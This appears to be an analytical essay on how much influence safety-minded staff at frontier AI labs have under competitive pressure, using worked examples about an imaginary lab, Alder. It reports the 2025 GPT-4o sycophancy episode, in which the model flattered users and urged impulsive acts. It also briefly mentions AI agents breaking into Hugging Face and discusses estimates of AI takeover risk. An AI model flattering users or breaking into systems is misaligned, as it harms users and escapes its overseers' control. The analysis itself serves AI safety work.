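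The framework lets the company judge whether another dangerous system would add much to the danger, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding that it would not. If two labs each justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the other, both can end up with less protection than either wanted. The requirement to stay more careful than the rival is meant to prevent this.

The same framework also pushed OpenAI towards caution. Its rule on "Critical" capabilities was one reason for the August pause, which came when investors wanted faster growth. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning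 run continues. This would give the people who write and check those documents a say in whether a run continues, which most employees now lack.

Anthropic's employees have some formal protection but no vote on the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports on the company's models. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the full reports, but now they get a version with a few passages removed. Any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect those who do. But since February, many of the company's safety plans have been public goals rather than firm commitments, so missing one may not count as a breach that employees can report.

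## Decisions that competitive pressure leaves open

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far kept their competitive positions despite the delays of 2026. A lab that can absorb a two-week delay can also choose a one-week delay or none, and competition doesn't determine which its leaders choose. Insiders can therefore answer the structural objection by arguing that competitive pressure limits leaders to a range of decisions without forcing a particular one.

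A decision is marginal if the time it takes fits within the lab's slack. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was marginal but still important, because it kept a model with a known fault away from the public. A two-year halt to training would not be marginal for any lab with a close rival. Some decisions take no time, such as which faults to look for first, or whether the testers report to the person who has to meet the release date.

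Insiders seldom know how much time their lab can spare, and a manager who dislikes a proposal can always answer that there is no time for it. They can check by looking at delays the lab accepted for other reasons. If the last launch slipped by a week because the advertising wasn't ready, and no customers left, the lab had at least a week to spare.

Slack is also limited. A lab with ten spare days could fit in any one of five three-day precautions, but no more than three of them. People who want different precautions therefore compete for the same days, and much of an insider's influence is over how the lab uses them.

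### Spending ten days well

Suppose Alder, the imaginary lab, can delay its next release by ten days before customers start to leave. Without further precautions, the release has a 30 per cent chance of causing a serious incident. The staff propose four measures. Each deals with different faults, so their benefits add up. One small team would have to carry them out, one after another.

| Measure | Time cost | Reduction in risk | Reduction per day |
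|---|---|---|---|
| Review by an outside firm | 9 days | 9 points | 1.0 |
| Second round of danger tests | 5 days | 7 points | 1.4 |
| Trial by Alder's own staff | 4 days | 6 points | 1.5 |
| Check on who can reach the model | 3 days | 3 points | 1.0 |

All four measures would take 21 days and reduce the risk to 5 per cent, but Alder has only ten days. Its managers choose the outside review, which takes nine days and has the largest single benefit, reducing the risk to 21 per cent. An insider then points out that the second round of tests and the staff trial would together also take nine days and reduce the risk to 17 per cent, the lowest that any combination can achieve within ten days.

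The insider can also reduce the time a measure takes. If someone prepares the tests in advance, so that they take three days instead of five, the access check also fits within the ten-day delay (3 + 4 + 3 = 10), and the risk falls to 14 per cent. Alder would have got the same result by accepting a twelve-day delay, but someone would have had to persuade the managers to let the lab fall further behind.

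Saving time does not always reduce the risk. Cutting the outside review from nine days to seven would change nothing, because the review and the access check would then fill the ten days and remove only 12 points, one fewer than the tests and the trial. The managers could also use the two saved days to release the model earlier, which would leave the risk at 17 per cent, so the insider should get them to agree on how the days will be used before finding a way to save them.

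If Alder has enough people to run all four measures at the same time, they would take nine days, the length of the longest, and the risk would fall to 5 per cent. A rich lab can spend money to avoid part of the delay, so its managers have a weaker excuse for saying that caution takes too long.

Some measures require extra computing power rather than extra time, and a lab can limit the amount by using them selectively. The forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives an example in which a precaution makes an action use 100 times as much computing power. If the lab applies it to one action in a thousand, total use rises by only about 10 per cent (0.999 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099). But to use the precaution this selectively, someone has to know which action in the thousand is dangerous.

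### A lab that agrees but is rushed, and a lab that disagrees

Alder's managers dropped the outside review as soon as the insider showed them something better, which is plausible only if they wanted what the insider wanted. Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the harm from AI systems that don't do what people intend, treats whether managers share an insider's goals as a separate question from how much pressure a lab is under. In Redwood's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026), Buck Shlegeris distinguished two kinds of developer. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the insider's beliefs and preferences, but something forces it to keep going, such as a rival a year behind whose success it would consider disastrous. The other kind gives the insider's concerns much less weight, and the insider has only some influence over it.

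A rushed developer that shares the insider's aims will adopt the precautions that reduce the most risk for the resources they require. An insider can help by reducing the resources that precautions require, or by finding out which dangers are real so that the lab stops spending resources on the wrong precautions. Shlegeris also favored enlarging such a developer's safety budget, but lobbying its leaders for this would be pointless if they made the same trade-offs as the insider, because they would already be spending as much on safety as the insider would. The insider could even help by making the lab faster, because a lab that is faster than it needs to be has room to be more cautious. Shlegeris thought this effect was weaker than it first appears, since advances leak to rivals through products, new hires and conversations at parties.

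At the other kind of developer, an insider's influence depends largely on why the leaders disagree. If they merely think the danger is less likely, evidence can change their minds, and they may be grateful for it. If they care more about profit, the insider needs something to bargain with, such as valuable colleagues who might leave. In the simplest bargain, the leaders accept changes up to some total limit and let the staff choose which. The staff then face the same choice as in Alder's table, except that the ten days are what the leaders will concede rather than what the market allows.

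This reasoning fails when leaders adopt precautions to satisfy somebody else, such as a regulator, the public or colleagues who haven't thought much about the issue. The leaders look for whatever pleases that audience with the least effort. Alder's managers might keep the outside review because customers have heard of the reviewing firm, even though two lesser-known measures would remove more risk in the same nine days. Redwood Research advises people in this position to judge a measure by its political feasibility, which includes how easily outsiders can understand it and check that the lab has adopted it.

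Lab leaders generally describe themselves as reasonable people in a hurry. The measures they refuse are some evidence of whether that description is accurate. Reasonable leaders in a hurry would reject measures that take too long but accept those that require almost no time or money. If they reject both, competition is a poor explanation for their decisions.

### Ten people on the inside

Shlegeris had earlier considered what insiders could do at a company whose leaders don't share their concern (*Ten people on the inside*, January 2025). He imagined a company that pays lip service to the risks of AI but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own systems might turn against it. Ten of its employees do take that possibility seriously, but they have little political capital, and the company tolerates them because that is easier than firing them.

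Shlegeris thought that ten thoughtful people inside a company could substantially reduce the risk, and that "ten is much better than zero". He imagined the group having about 3 per cent of the company's computing power, so their precautions have to use few resources. The precautions also can't make anyone else's work harder, or colleagues will undo them. But people at the company who want to do something can mostly just do it.

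He also expected the ten to have outside help, since far more worried people would be outside the company than inside it. If the careless company were well ahead of its rivals, more careful labs could do research that the ten could use at their company. If it were level with several rivals, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave generally useful research to others.

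Several readers doubted that such a group would get the resources. If a company divided its computing power by headcount, ten people among a thousand researchers would get 1 per cent. The reader who had talked Shlegeris up to 3 per cent argued that some of the group's work would be useful to the company for other reasons. Another, drawing on experience at Google, suggested 0.3 per cent, because the company would value the group's work less than anyone else's. A third noted that OpenAI once promised a safety team a fifth of the computing power it had at the time, spread over four years, and then took it back. Three per cent of a lab's current total would probably be more than OpenAI had promised.

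The tenfold gap between these figures matters less than it seems, because the reader who proposed 0.3 per cent thought that was enough for useful work. That reader objected mainly to the other condition, arguing that in a large company there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder, since even asking a colleague for information takes up the colleague's time. The reader later allowed that a few measures might be only a small nuisance. Other readers worried that the company would keep its teams apart, stop hiring people who raise such concerns, or move its most dangerous work to a small trusted group that excluded the ten.

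Neither side had data. OpenAI's new monitoring is a larger sacrifice than the ten could have imposed on their colleagues, but it came after the break-ins. It is evidence of how much a lab will give up once its leaders are alarmed, but only weak evidence of how much a small group can get them to give up before then.

Shlegeris has become less keen on the idea. He wrote in June 2026 that a few people using techniques that need few resources could still be an important source of safety, but that he now put more weight on pressing companies to make bigger sacrifices. Estimates by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt suggest why. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks several plans by the political will they require, with a small inside team near the bottom. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7 per cent with the most political will and 75 per cent with almost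 no effort. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who roughly shares them should want to increase a lab's political will as well as work within its limits.

### When users' approval outweighed testers' doubts

A lab can have enough time for caution and still decide against it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

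Before the launch, OpenAI had run its standard tests and had experts and a small number of users try the model. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had to choose between the users' measured approval and the experts' impression, and it went with the users.

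By Sunday 27 April it was clear this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI did not blame the decision on a rival or a deadline. Another week of testing would have delayed a change to a model that customers already had, so the decision was marginal, but OpenAI still went against the experts' judgment. Financial pressure may still have played a part, because a company that sells subscriptions pays attention to what users like. The update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had probably helped to make the model more agreeable.

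The experts' remark that the new version was "slightly off", though, was a weak argument against a favourable test with real users, and a company that halted a launch for every such remark would release very little. Someone who had counted how often the old and new versions agreed with a foolish plan would have had a much better chance of stopping the launch.

OpenAI then changed its release process to give this kind of judgment more weight. It promised to treat deception, unreliability, false statements and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and users liked the model. It also said it would test for sycophancy, take experts' hands-on impressions more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

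An insider who helps write a rule like this can affect every later launch without having to win the argument again each time. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits the 2025 promise, though OpenAI had other reasons for caution by then.

### How much difference executives make

Management researchers have argued for decades about whether leaders or circumstances determine what companies do. One school holds that inertia and the environment leave leaders little choice, a more general form of the structural objection. In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed that the answer varies with managerial discretion, the latitude an executive has in a given situation. Slack, measured in days, is one kind of discretion. The amount of discretion depends on the industry, the organisation and the executive, and it does not extend to decisions that powerful stakeholders would reject.

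If competition left no discretion, companies in the same industry would behave alike. *Attentional Homogeneity in Industries* (Abrahamson and Hambrick, 1997) compared what companies paid attention to in their letters to shareholders across 14 industries, and found that the letters varied more in industries where managers had more discretion. The frontier labs seem to have some discretion by this standard. OpenAI paused in August 2026 while Anthropic saw no need to, and the two have made different promises about what they will do if a rival is careless. Some of this difference may only reflect their circumstances, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

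Other researchers have tried to measure how much chief executives matter by following many companies over many years and dividing the variation in results between the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. *Has the “CEO effect” increased in recent decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) did this for 1,015 American companies. Chief executives accounted for 7.8 per cent of the variation in return on assets (profit divided by assets) in 1950–69 and 15.7 per cent in 1990–2009. A second statistical method gave 13.8 and 22.9 per cent. Under the first method, the industry's share fell from 16.1 to 3.5 per cent.

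Some of the company performance credited to chief executives is probably luck. Markus Fitza simulated companies whose results depended only on chance, and the usual method still showed an effect from their leaders. Carrier Management (2015) reported his conclusion that chance could account for over 70 per cent of the effect in earlier studies, which would reduce an estimate of 15 per cent to less than 5. Quigley and Graffin (2017) disagreed, and Fitza (2017) defended his result in *How much do CEOs really matter?*

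Newer work mostly suggests that chief executives have a small effect on company performance. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that knowing who ran a company did little to improve predictions on data the models had not seen. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025) used records of every Hungarian firm from 1992 to 2022 to compare real changes of chief executive with made-up changes at firms that had kept theirs. It found that a better chief executive raised performance by 3 per cent and a worse one lowered it by 2 per cent.

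Leaders' influence on profit is a poor guide to their influence on caution, however, because a leader can choose how careful to be but can only try to be profitable. Corporate social responsibility, meaning what a company does for people other than its owners beyond what the law requires, is a closer comparison. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, attributed about 30 per cent of the variation in it to chief executives. Their method tends to attribute more to leaders than older methods do, and an earlier study that used it attributed 38.5 per cent of the variation in return on assets, a measure of profitability, to leaders. The 30 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that leaders have more control over social responsibility than over profit.

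All these figures measure differences between companies, so they would not reflect a pressure that affected every company equally. Suppose every lab tests its models for about two weeks because rivals would overtake any lab that took longer, and a careful or careless leader adds or removes one day. Leaders would then account for all the variation in testing time, though they could change it by only a day. Chief executives can therefore explain a large share of the differences between companies even if competition leaves them little room to choose.

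Applying the figures to staff below the chief executive is also risky. *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) covers 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers. The chief executives accounted for 9.8 per cent of the variation in return on assets, and the other managers for 7.4 per cent. Most of the managers' share came from those the current chief executive had appointed. Managers left over from a predecessor accounted for 1.9 per cent, and for only 0.3 per cent where the chief executive had served more than six years, perhaps partly because few of them remained by then. If executives the chief executive didn't choose have this little influence, a researcher several levels below them probably has even less, at least on profit.

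Evidence from the computer game industry is more encouraging. Mollick's *People and process, suits and innovators* (2012) separated the influence of individuals from that of their companies. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why middle managers may be the most important people in your company* reports his figures for 854 games. Producers, the middle managers who handle budgets and deadlines, accounted for 22.3 per cent of the variation in revenue between games, companies for 21.3 per cent, and the designers who came up with the ideas for just over 7 per cent.

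By analogy, an insider might gain more influence by running a release schedule than by having the best ideas about safety. The analogy is loose, because a game's producer leads dozens of people and a frontier model involves far more. The producers were also trying to make games that sold, as their employers wanted, so Mollick's figures can't show how much influence they would have had if their goals had differed from their employers'.

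### Whether a tiny chance is enough

Some people grant that an insider has very little influence but argue that the job is still worth taking. Rogero's reader thought that raising the odds of a good outcome from 20 to 20.01 per cent was enough to justify it. If the alternative is the death of all eight billion people alive, one extra chance in 10,000 of avoiding it saves 800,000 lives on average, which is more than all but a very few careers save.

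This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses an influence because it is small. It doesn't answer the structural objection, which implies that the influence is zero, because multiplying zero by eight billion still gives zero. But someone who is unsure how much slack a lab has can't be sure that the influence is zero. Suppose a measure would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that Alder has enough slack for its leaders to accept it. On average, the insider who proposes it reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points (0.2 ÷ 20), which matches the reader's figure.

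Vast stakes multiply harm too. If the same employee's work also made dangerous models arrive sooner, and this lowered the odds by 0.02 points, taking the job would cause 800,000 deaths on average instead of preventing that many. To know whether the job would save lives overall, one would have to estimate both effects to within about a hundredth of a point, but well-informed people disagree about the overall odds by tens of points.

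The stakes also multiply the value of every other job that affects the odds. Someone who could raise the odds by 0.01 points in a lab might raise them by 0.02 points by working on regulation or for an outside research group. The comparison is the same whether eight billion lives are at stake or eight thousand. High stakes are therefore a reason to choose a career with great care, but not to favor a lab over other jobs.

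### Whether staff can add speed but not caution

Critics of lab jobs claim that insiders can't slow a lab down but do help speed it up. Both claims can be true only if the lab accepts help with speed and refuses help with caution. That happens when a lab has no slack left. Suppose one researcher at Alder finds a way to save five days and another proposes a check that takes five. While Alder has ten days to spare, its leaders can accept both. Once those days are gone, they can still accept the first proposal, but to make room for the check they have to either drop another precaution or use the five days the first researcher saved. Leaders who share the insiders' aims might well use the saved days for the check, and leaders who don't will probably release earlier.

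Even at a lab under little competitive pressure, safety researchers can have less influence than engineers who make training faster. The engineers need the consent of colleagues whose work will get easier, whereas safety researchers usually need the consent of colleagues whose work will get harder. If readers of *Ten people on the inside* are right, nearly every useful precaution makes colleagues' work harder. The benefits of speed and popularity are also easier to measure than the risks. When OpenAI decided whether to release the GPT-4o update, it had figures for users' approval but only an impression of the danger.

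Safety research can make models more capable. *When is AI safety research harmful*, another forum post, points out that a safer system is more useful to its owners, who presumably don't want a catastrophe. Research on teaching a system what people value might also require large advances in its abilities, such as a much better grasp of human psychology. So a researcher who is hired for safety and never works on anything else may still help the lab move faster.

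One more safety researcher can also make a bigger difference when a company has few of them. If 990 researchers at a company work on making models more capable and ten worry about catastrophe, one more hire enlarges the first group by 0.1 per cent or the second by 10 per cent. The company could also replace the capabilities hire more easily. For this reason Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff. He made an exception for Anthropic because he thought many others there would try to put reasonable precautions in place, so one more person would add much less.

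The critics' two claims therefore fit some insiders much better than others. They fit a researcher whose methods make the next model more useful and whose warnings all call for delays longer than the lab can absorb. A tester who finds a way to do five days' work in three is a poor fit, provided that managers don't use the two saved days to release the model sooner.

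## Whether insiders matter most when labs are roughly tied

A shrinking lead changes several things at once, so an insider does not necessarily count for most when two labs are level. Pivotality, meaning how much a small change in one lab's speed alters which lab finishes first, goes up, since a few days can decide the race between level labs. But the labs also have less slack, so the leaders are less willing to wait. Staff who are hard to replace may gain bargaining power, because losing them sets the lab back more.

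### The price of ten days

Suppose Alder is *L* days ahead of Birch, but nobody can predict exactly when either will finish. The gap between their finishing dates follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of *L* and a standard deviation of 60 days. Alder's chance of finishing first is then Φ(*L*/60), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Delaying Alder by *d* days lowers that chance to Φ((*L* − *d*)/60).

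If the labs are level, a ten-day delay lowers Alder's chance by 6.6 percentage points, from 50 to 43.4 per cent. If Alder is 120 days ahead, the same delay lowers it by about 1.1 points, from 97.72 to 96.66 per cent.

Alder's slack depends on how much of its chance its leaders are willing to give up. The last column of this table assumes they will accept any delay that lowers that chance by no more than five points.

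| Alder's lead | Chance of finishing first | Cost of a ten-day delay | Longest delay the leaders accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.6 points | 7.5 days |
| 30 days | 69% | 6.1 points | 8 days |
| 60 days | 84% | 4.4 points | 11 days |
| 120 days | 98% | 1.1 points | 33 days |
| 180 days | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 82 days |

The same 6.6 points measure both how pivotal an insider at a tied lab is and how much the lab would lose by taking that insider's advice to wait, so the more pivotal the insider is, the more the lab would lose by waiting.

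How much more a delay matters at a tie depends on the assumed standard deviation of 60 days, which is an invented figure. If it is 180 days, a ten-day delay lowers a lab's chance of arriving first by 2.2 percentage points at a tie and 1.8 points with a 120-day lead. If it is 20 days, the same delay lowers that chance by 19 points at a tie and by almost nothing with the lead. A tie makes even less difference in Gan's model, which gives the odds of winning the commercial prize, something a lab can do without arriving first. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only about 1.08, so with two labs a ten-day delay lowers the chance of winning by about 0.6 points whether they are level or four months apart. Working at a tied lab therefore gives a researcher unusual influence only if a short lead largely decides the outcome.

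The leading labs have not behaved as if a delay of a few weeks would decide the race. If the gap between two tied labs' finish dates has a standard deviation of 60 days, OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have reduced an even chance of finishing first to 41 per cent, and Anthropic's six-week delay would reduce it to 24 per cent. Perhaps the labs cared enough about the danger to accept those odds. More likely, they don't see a single finish line close enough for six weeks to determine who gets there first. If the standard deviation is a year, a six-week delay lowers the chance by less than five points. But forecasts should narrow as a finish line approaches, and the same delay would then hurt a tied lab's chances more, so insiders who want a delay may find it easier to get one early.

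### What a tie rewards and what a lead rewards

Alder's leaders would refuse a ten-day test if the lab were tied but accept it if the lab were 60 days ahead, even if the insider made the same case both times. A tie therefore favors insiders whose proposals take no time and those who speed up other work, freeing days for tests.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy fits this pattern. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the change inside the company took "significant responsibility" for it. So one person can apparently shape policy a good deal at a lab in a close race, but this change removed a promise to delay.

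People who plan for long delays usually assume that the company has a lead over its competitors. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead. The company keeps improving its models until they can take over safety research, then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It pauses late because more capable models can do more of the research, and it reserves some of its lead because the models will need time to work after humans hand over to them. Even under this plan, the roadmap calls a takeover by AI with unintended goals arguably the most likely outcome.

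A lab that is tied with its rivals has no lead to give up for a pause of several months. The roadmap considers having the company stop anyway, let its rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research that those rivals could use. It calls this politically unlikely, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. An insider who wants such a pause therefore needs a lab that is ahead and executives who are willing to give up some of that lead.

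### When it matters who finishes first

An engineer's ability to change which lab wins matters for safety only if the labs differ in caution. Suppose the danger depends only on which lab finishes first, and that Alder's system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Birch's a 30 per cent chance. If the labs are tied, the overall risk is 20 per cent. An engineer who saves Alder ten days raises its chance of winning by 6.6 points and so lowers the overall risk by 1.3 points (0.066 × 20). At Birch, the same engineer would raise the risk by 1.3 points. If both systems carried a 20 per cent risk, helping either lab win would not change the overall risk.

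The difference in caution also determines whether a delay is worthwhile. If a precaution takes Alder ten days and the labs are tied, it has to cut the risk from Alder's own system by about three percentage points, from 10 to 7 per cent, to offset the greater chance that Birch wins. If Alder has a 120-day lead, a cut of 0.2 points is enough. Lab leaders who say they can't slow down because their rivals are less responsible have this calculation in mind, and at a tie it is a serious argument against precautions that take a long time and reduce risk only slightly.

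But this argument fails if Birch is as careful as Alder. Any precaution that makes Alder's system safer then lowers the overall risk, however long it takes, because a win by Birch is no worse for the world. Alder still loses 6.6 percentage points of its chance of winning, so its leaders may refuse a delay that would make everyone safer, sincerely believing that they are protecting the world from Birch. Good evidence about a rival's precautions is therefore most useful when labs are tied.

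A ten-day delay at Birch would help even if the staff did nothing with the time, because Alder would be more likely to finish first. But Birch's leaders would lose as much from the delay as Alder's would from theirs, and are presumably less willing to accept the loss. Contributors to the forum discussion *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* disagreed about where an insider should go for much the same reason. One suggested that Google DeepMind, which is larger and more bureaucratic, would be much harder to influence than Anthropic. Another guessed that neither company had a good enough safety culture, but that Anthropic might still acquire one. Neither contributor offered much evidence, but they were right to ask how far an insider could change a lab as well as how careful it already was.

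All this assumes that only the winner's system is dangerous. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab, and each lab's caution matters whatever its position in the race. *Ten people on the inside* seems to rest on a similar view, since Shlegeris hoped that every major developer would have at least some staff working hard on these risks. If that view is right, pivotality is irrelevant, and an insider at a third-place lab can matter as much as one at the leading lab.

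### Five level labs

With five equal labs, Alder finishes first only a fifth of the time, and its caution affects the leading system only when it does. If Alder's risk is 10 per cent and each of the other four labs' is 30 per cent, the overall risk is 26 per cent. An insider who halves Alder's risk without delaying it lowers the overall risk by one percentage point. The same work would lower it by 2.5 points in a tie with Birch alone, and by 4.9 points if Alder were 120 days ahead of Birch. So in a tie, a safety measure that takes no time is easier to get adopted than one that causes a delay, but it does the most good at a lab that is nearly certain to win.

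Delay is also harder to obtain in a five-way tie. A ten-day delay lowers Alder's chance by about five points, which is a quarter of its 20 per cent chance. In a two-way tie, the same delay lowers it by more, 6.6 points, but that is only about an eighth of a 50 per cent chance.

In most other models, caution becomes harder as more labs compete. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 5 per cent when there are two labs, 8.3 per cent when there are three, and 10.6 per cent when there are four. These figures assume that the labs divide a fixed amount of danger between them, so each cares less about its own share as more labs join. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the required reduction stops rising, and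 Gan's formula gives about 7.5 per cent for both two labs and five.

An insider can escape the one-fifth limit by publishing. If all five labs adopted a free measure that halved their risk, the overall risk would fall from 26 to 13 per cent, which is thirteen times the benefit of using it only at Alder. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that published work from one lab may improve safety at all of them, while someone who wants to improve a system directly has to be "at the important lab itself". In a five-way tie nobody knows which lab that is, so work that other labs can use is worth more.

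*Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that employees may be under a strict agreement not to take alignment insights outside the company. Shlegeris advises insiders at a careless company with several equally advanced competitors to leave public research to others, but this makes sense only if others are doing it. If they aren't, the insider gives up the larger benefit of public research for the smaller benefit of work inside one company. Anyone considering a job at one of several roughly tied labs should probably ask about its publication rules before its release rules.

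### What economists have found about close races

The economics paper *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models two competitors who watch each other's progress while chance also affects how fast each advances. In their model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. The bell curve would suggest the same, because extra effort is most likely to change the winner when the competitors are close.

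The earlier *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) considers a race without technological uncertainty. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. Without uncertainty, then, a leader would have plenty of slack. Frontier labs look much more like the competitors in the 1987 model, since nobody knows in advance which training run will work.

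In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), chance also gives a competitor that isn't far behind a reason to stay in the race, since a risky move might let it catch up. Without such moves, it would give up after falling even slightly behind. For an AI lab, skipping a set of tests would be one such move. An insider may therefore find it harder to influence a lab that has just lost the lead than one that is exactly tied.

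*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) provides the best-known evidence from real industries. In its model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Level firms do more research when competition is fierce, because competition reduces their profits while they are level and makes getting ahead more valuable. A trailing firm does less, because fierce competition reduces what it would earn by catching up. If firms can't copy each other for free, moving from full collusion to full competition raises a level firm's research by 41 per cent and lowers a trailing firm's by 20 per cent. The leader does no research, because the model lets its rival copy its previous technology as soon as it moves ahead again.

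Aghion and colleagues compared these predictions with the patents of 311 listed British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell, forming an upside-down U. Firms that were technologically close innovated more at every level of competition, and their curve was steeper. The pattern held when Aghion and colleagues used privatisations, European trade reforms and competition rulings to separate the effect of competition on innovation from the effect of innovation on competition. Griffith and Van Reenen later reviewed the research that followed in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*.

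The British data support the claim that close rivals push each other to move faster. They don't show that close rivals are less careful, because patents measure new technology, not the testing behind it. A tied lab could in principle speed up its research and keep its safety tests. It has to choose between them only when both need the same people, computing power or time, as they often do at a frontier lab.

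Aghion and colleagues also found that gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries. Firms that try to escape a tie sometimes succeed, so a lab that is tied with its rivals when someone applies for a job there may be ahead or behind by the time that person has any influence.

Results from experiments with people are more mixed. Fernández Domingos and Han mention earlier contest experiments in which participants often took more risk when they were unlikely to win, which would make a trailing lab more reckless than a tied one. In their own AI race game, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just chosen safely. That result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the analysis left out players' first moves. If a player had just chosen the unsafe option, a bigger lead did not make the next choice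 safer. A lead may therefore help a careful lab stay careful but not make a careless lab safer.

### Restraint that starts from a tie

Economic theory does not rule out restraint between tied labs. In one of the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a leader that isn't too far beyond what safety research can handle stops and lets its rival catch up. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety research does. In the example where holding back alone costs a leader 1.5 per cent, level firms each earn 0.40 times their initial profit if they hold back together, compared with about 0.345 times if they race. Fudenberg and Koh also show that a threat to race forever after any breach can sustain such an agreement.

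This is the best case for thinking that an insider has more influence in a tie. Neither lab has to give up a lead to join the agreement, and each stands to gain about 16 per cent by joining. An insider who can persuade Alder's leaders that Birch would match a pause is offering them something they want, whereas one who asks them to pause whatever Birch does is asking them to accept all the disadvantages of pausing. But the argument works only if each lab can see what the other is doing. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* doubted that labs could tell how far ahead a rival was, because some of the information would stay private. The reader suggested that labs find ways to prove their lead without revealing how they got it, and combine that proof with enforceable promises to yield.

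In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. The labs would be permanently tied but under no pressure from each other, because the pressure in a close race comes from the hope of breaking the tie. Gan doesn't expect real publication to work so well, because labs would publish late and withhold some research, and what they did publish would also inform foreign rivals.

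### Bargaining power

A tie makes some employees more valuable. If a researcher's departure would delay Alder by five days, it would reduce Alder's chance of winning by 3.3 percentage points in a tie, but by only 0.5 points with a 120-day lead. Alder's leaders should therefore be willing to pay nearly seven times as much to keep the researcher when the labs are tied.

However, the researcher can't use this power to obtain a longer delay. The leaders lose five days if the researcher leaves, but ten if they agree to a ten-day test to prevent that. A tie makes each lost day more harmful in both cases, so five days is the most they would concede, whatever their lead. The tie does make it easier for the researcher to obtain things that take no time, such as money, computing power for safety work or permission to publish.

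The threat is stronger if the researcher might join Birch and speed it up by five days. Alder would then face a swing of ten days, and its leaders might accept the test. But an insider who believes that Birch is more dangerous would be reluctant to carry out that threat, and Alder's leaders can probably guess this. An engineer who cares only about pay can make the threat more convincingly than someone who took the job for the sake of safety.

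Under these calculations, people who make the lab faster have more influence. If a safety researcher's departure wouldn't delay anything, a tie gives that person no extra power, and less scrupulous leaders might welcome the time saved. The researcher would have more power if a training run couldn't continue without their work. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation for its largest runs would create this dependence, because losing the people who write and check the documents could delay a run just as losing engineers could.

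The engineers' advantage may not last. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that as capital replaces labour in AI development, labs will stop needing to appease the researchers who build their models and will concentrate on enriching shareholders. The twelve-month timeline is a guess, but the mechanism is plausible. If AI systems did so much of the work that a researcher's departure delayed Alder by one day instead of five, Alder would lose 0.7 points at a tie instead of 3.3. The researcher would then have a fifth of the bargaining power, even if the race were just as close.

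## Resignation, dissent and joint statements by staff

In the earlier example, one researcher's departure would delay Alder by five days, so its leaders would not run a ten-day test to keep that person. If three such researchers threatened to leave together, the leaders would lose fifteen days by refusing and only ten by agreeing. Staff who act together can therefore win a delay that none could win alone. OpenAI's employees used this kind of threat in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman.

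But if only Alder runs the test, it still falls ten days further behind Birch. If staff at both labs got their leaders to run it, neither lab would lose ground to the other.

### A promise to slow down if the rival does

Suppose Alder and Birch each choose whether to race or to slow down. The table shows how much their leaders value each outcome, given both its profit and its risk of catastrophe. Alder's payoff comes first.

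| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Alder races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

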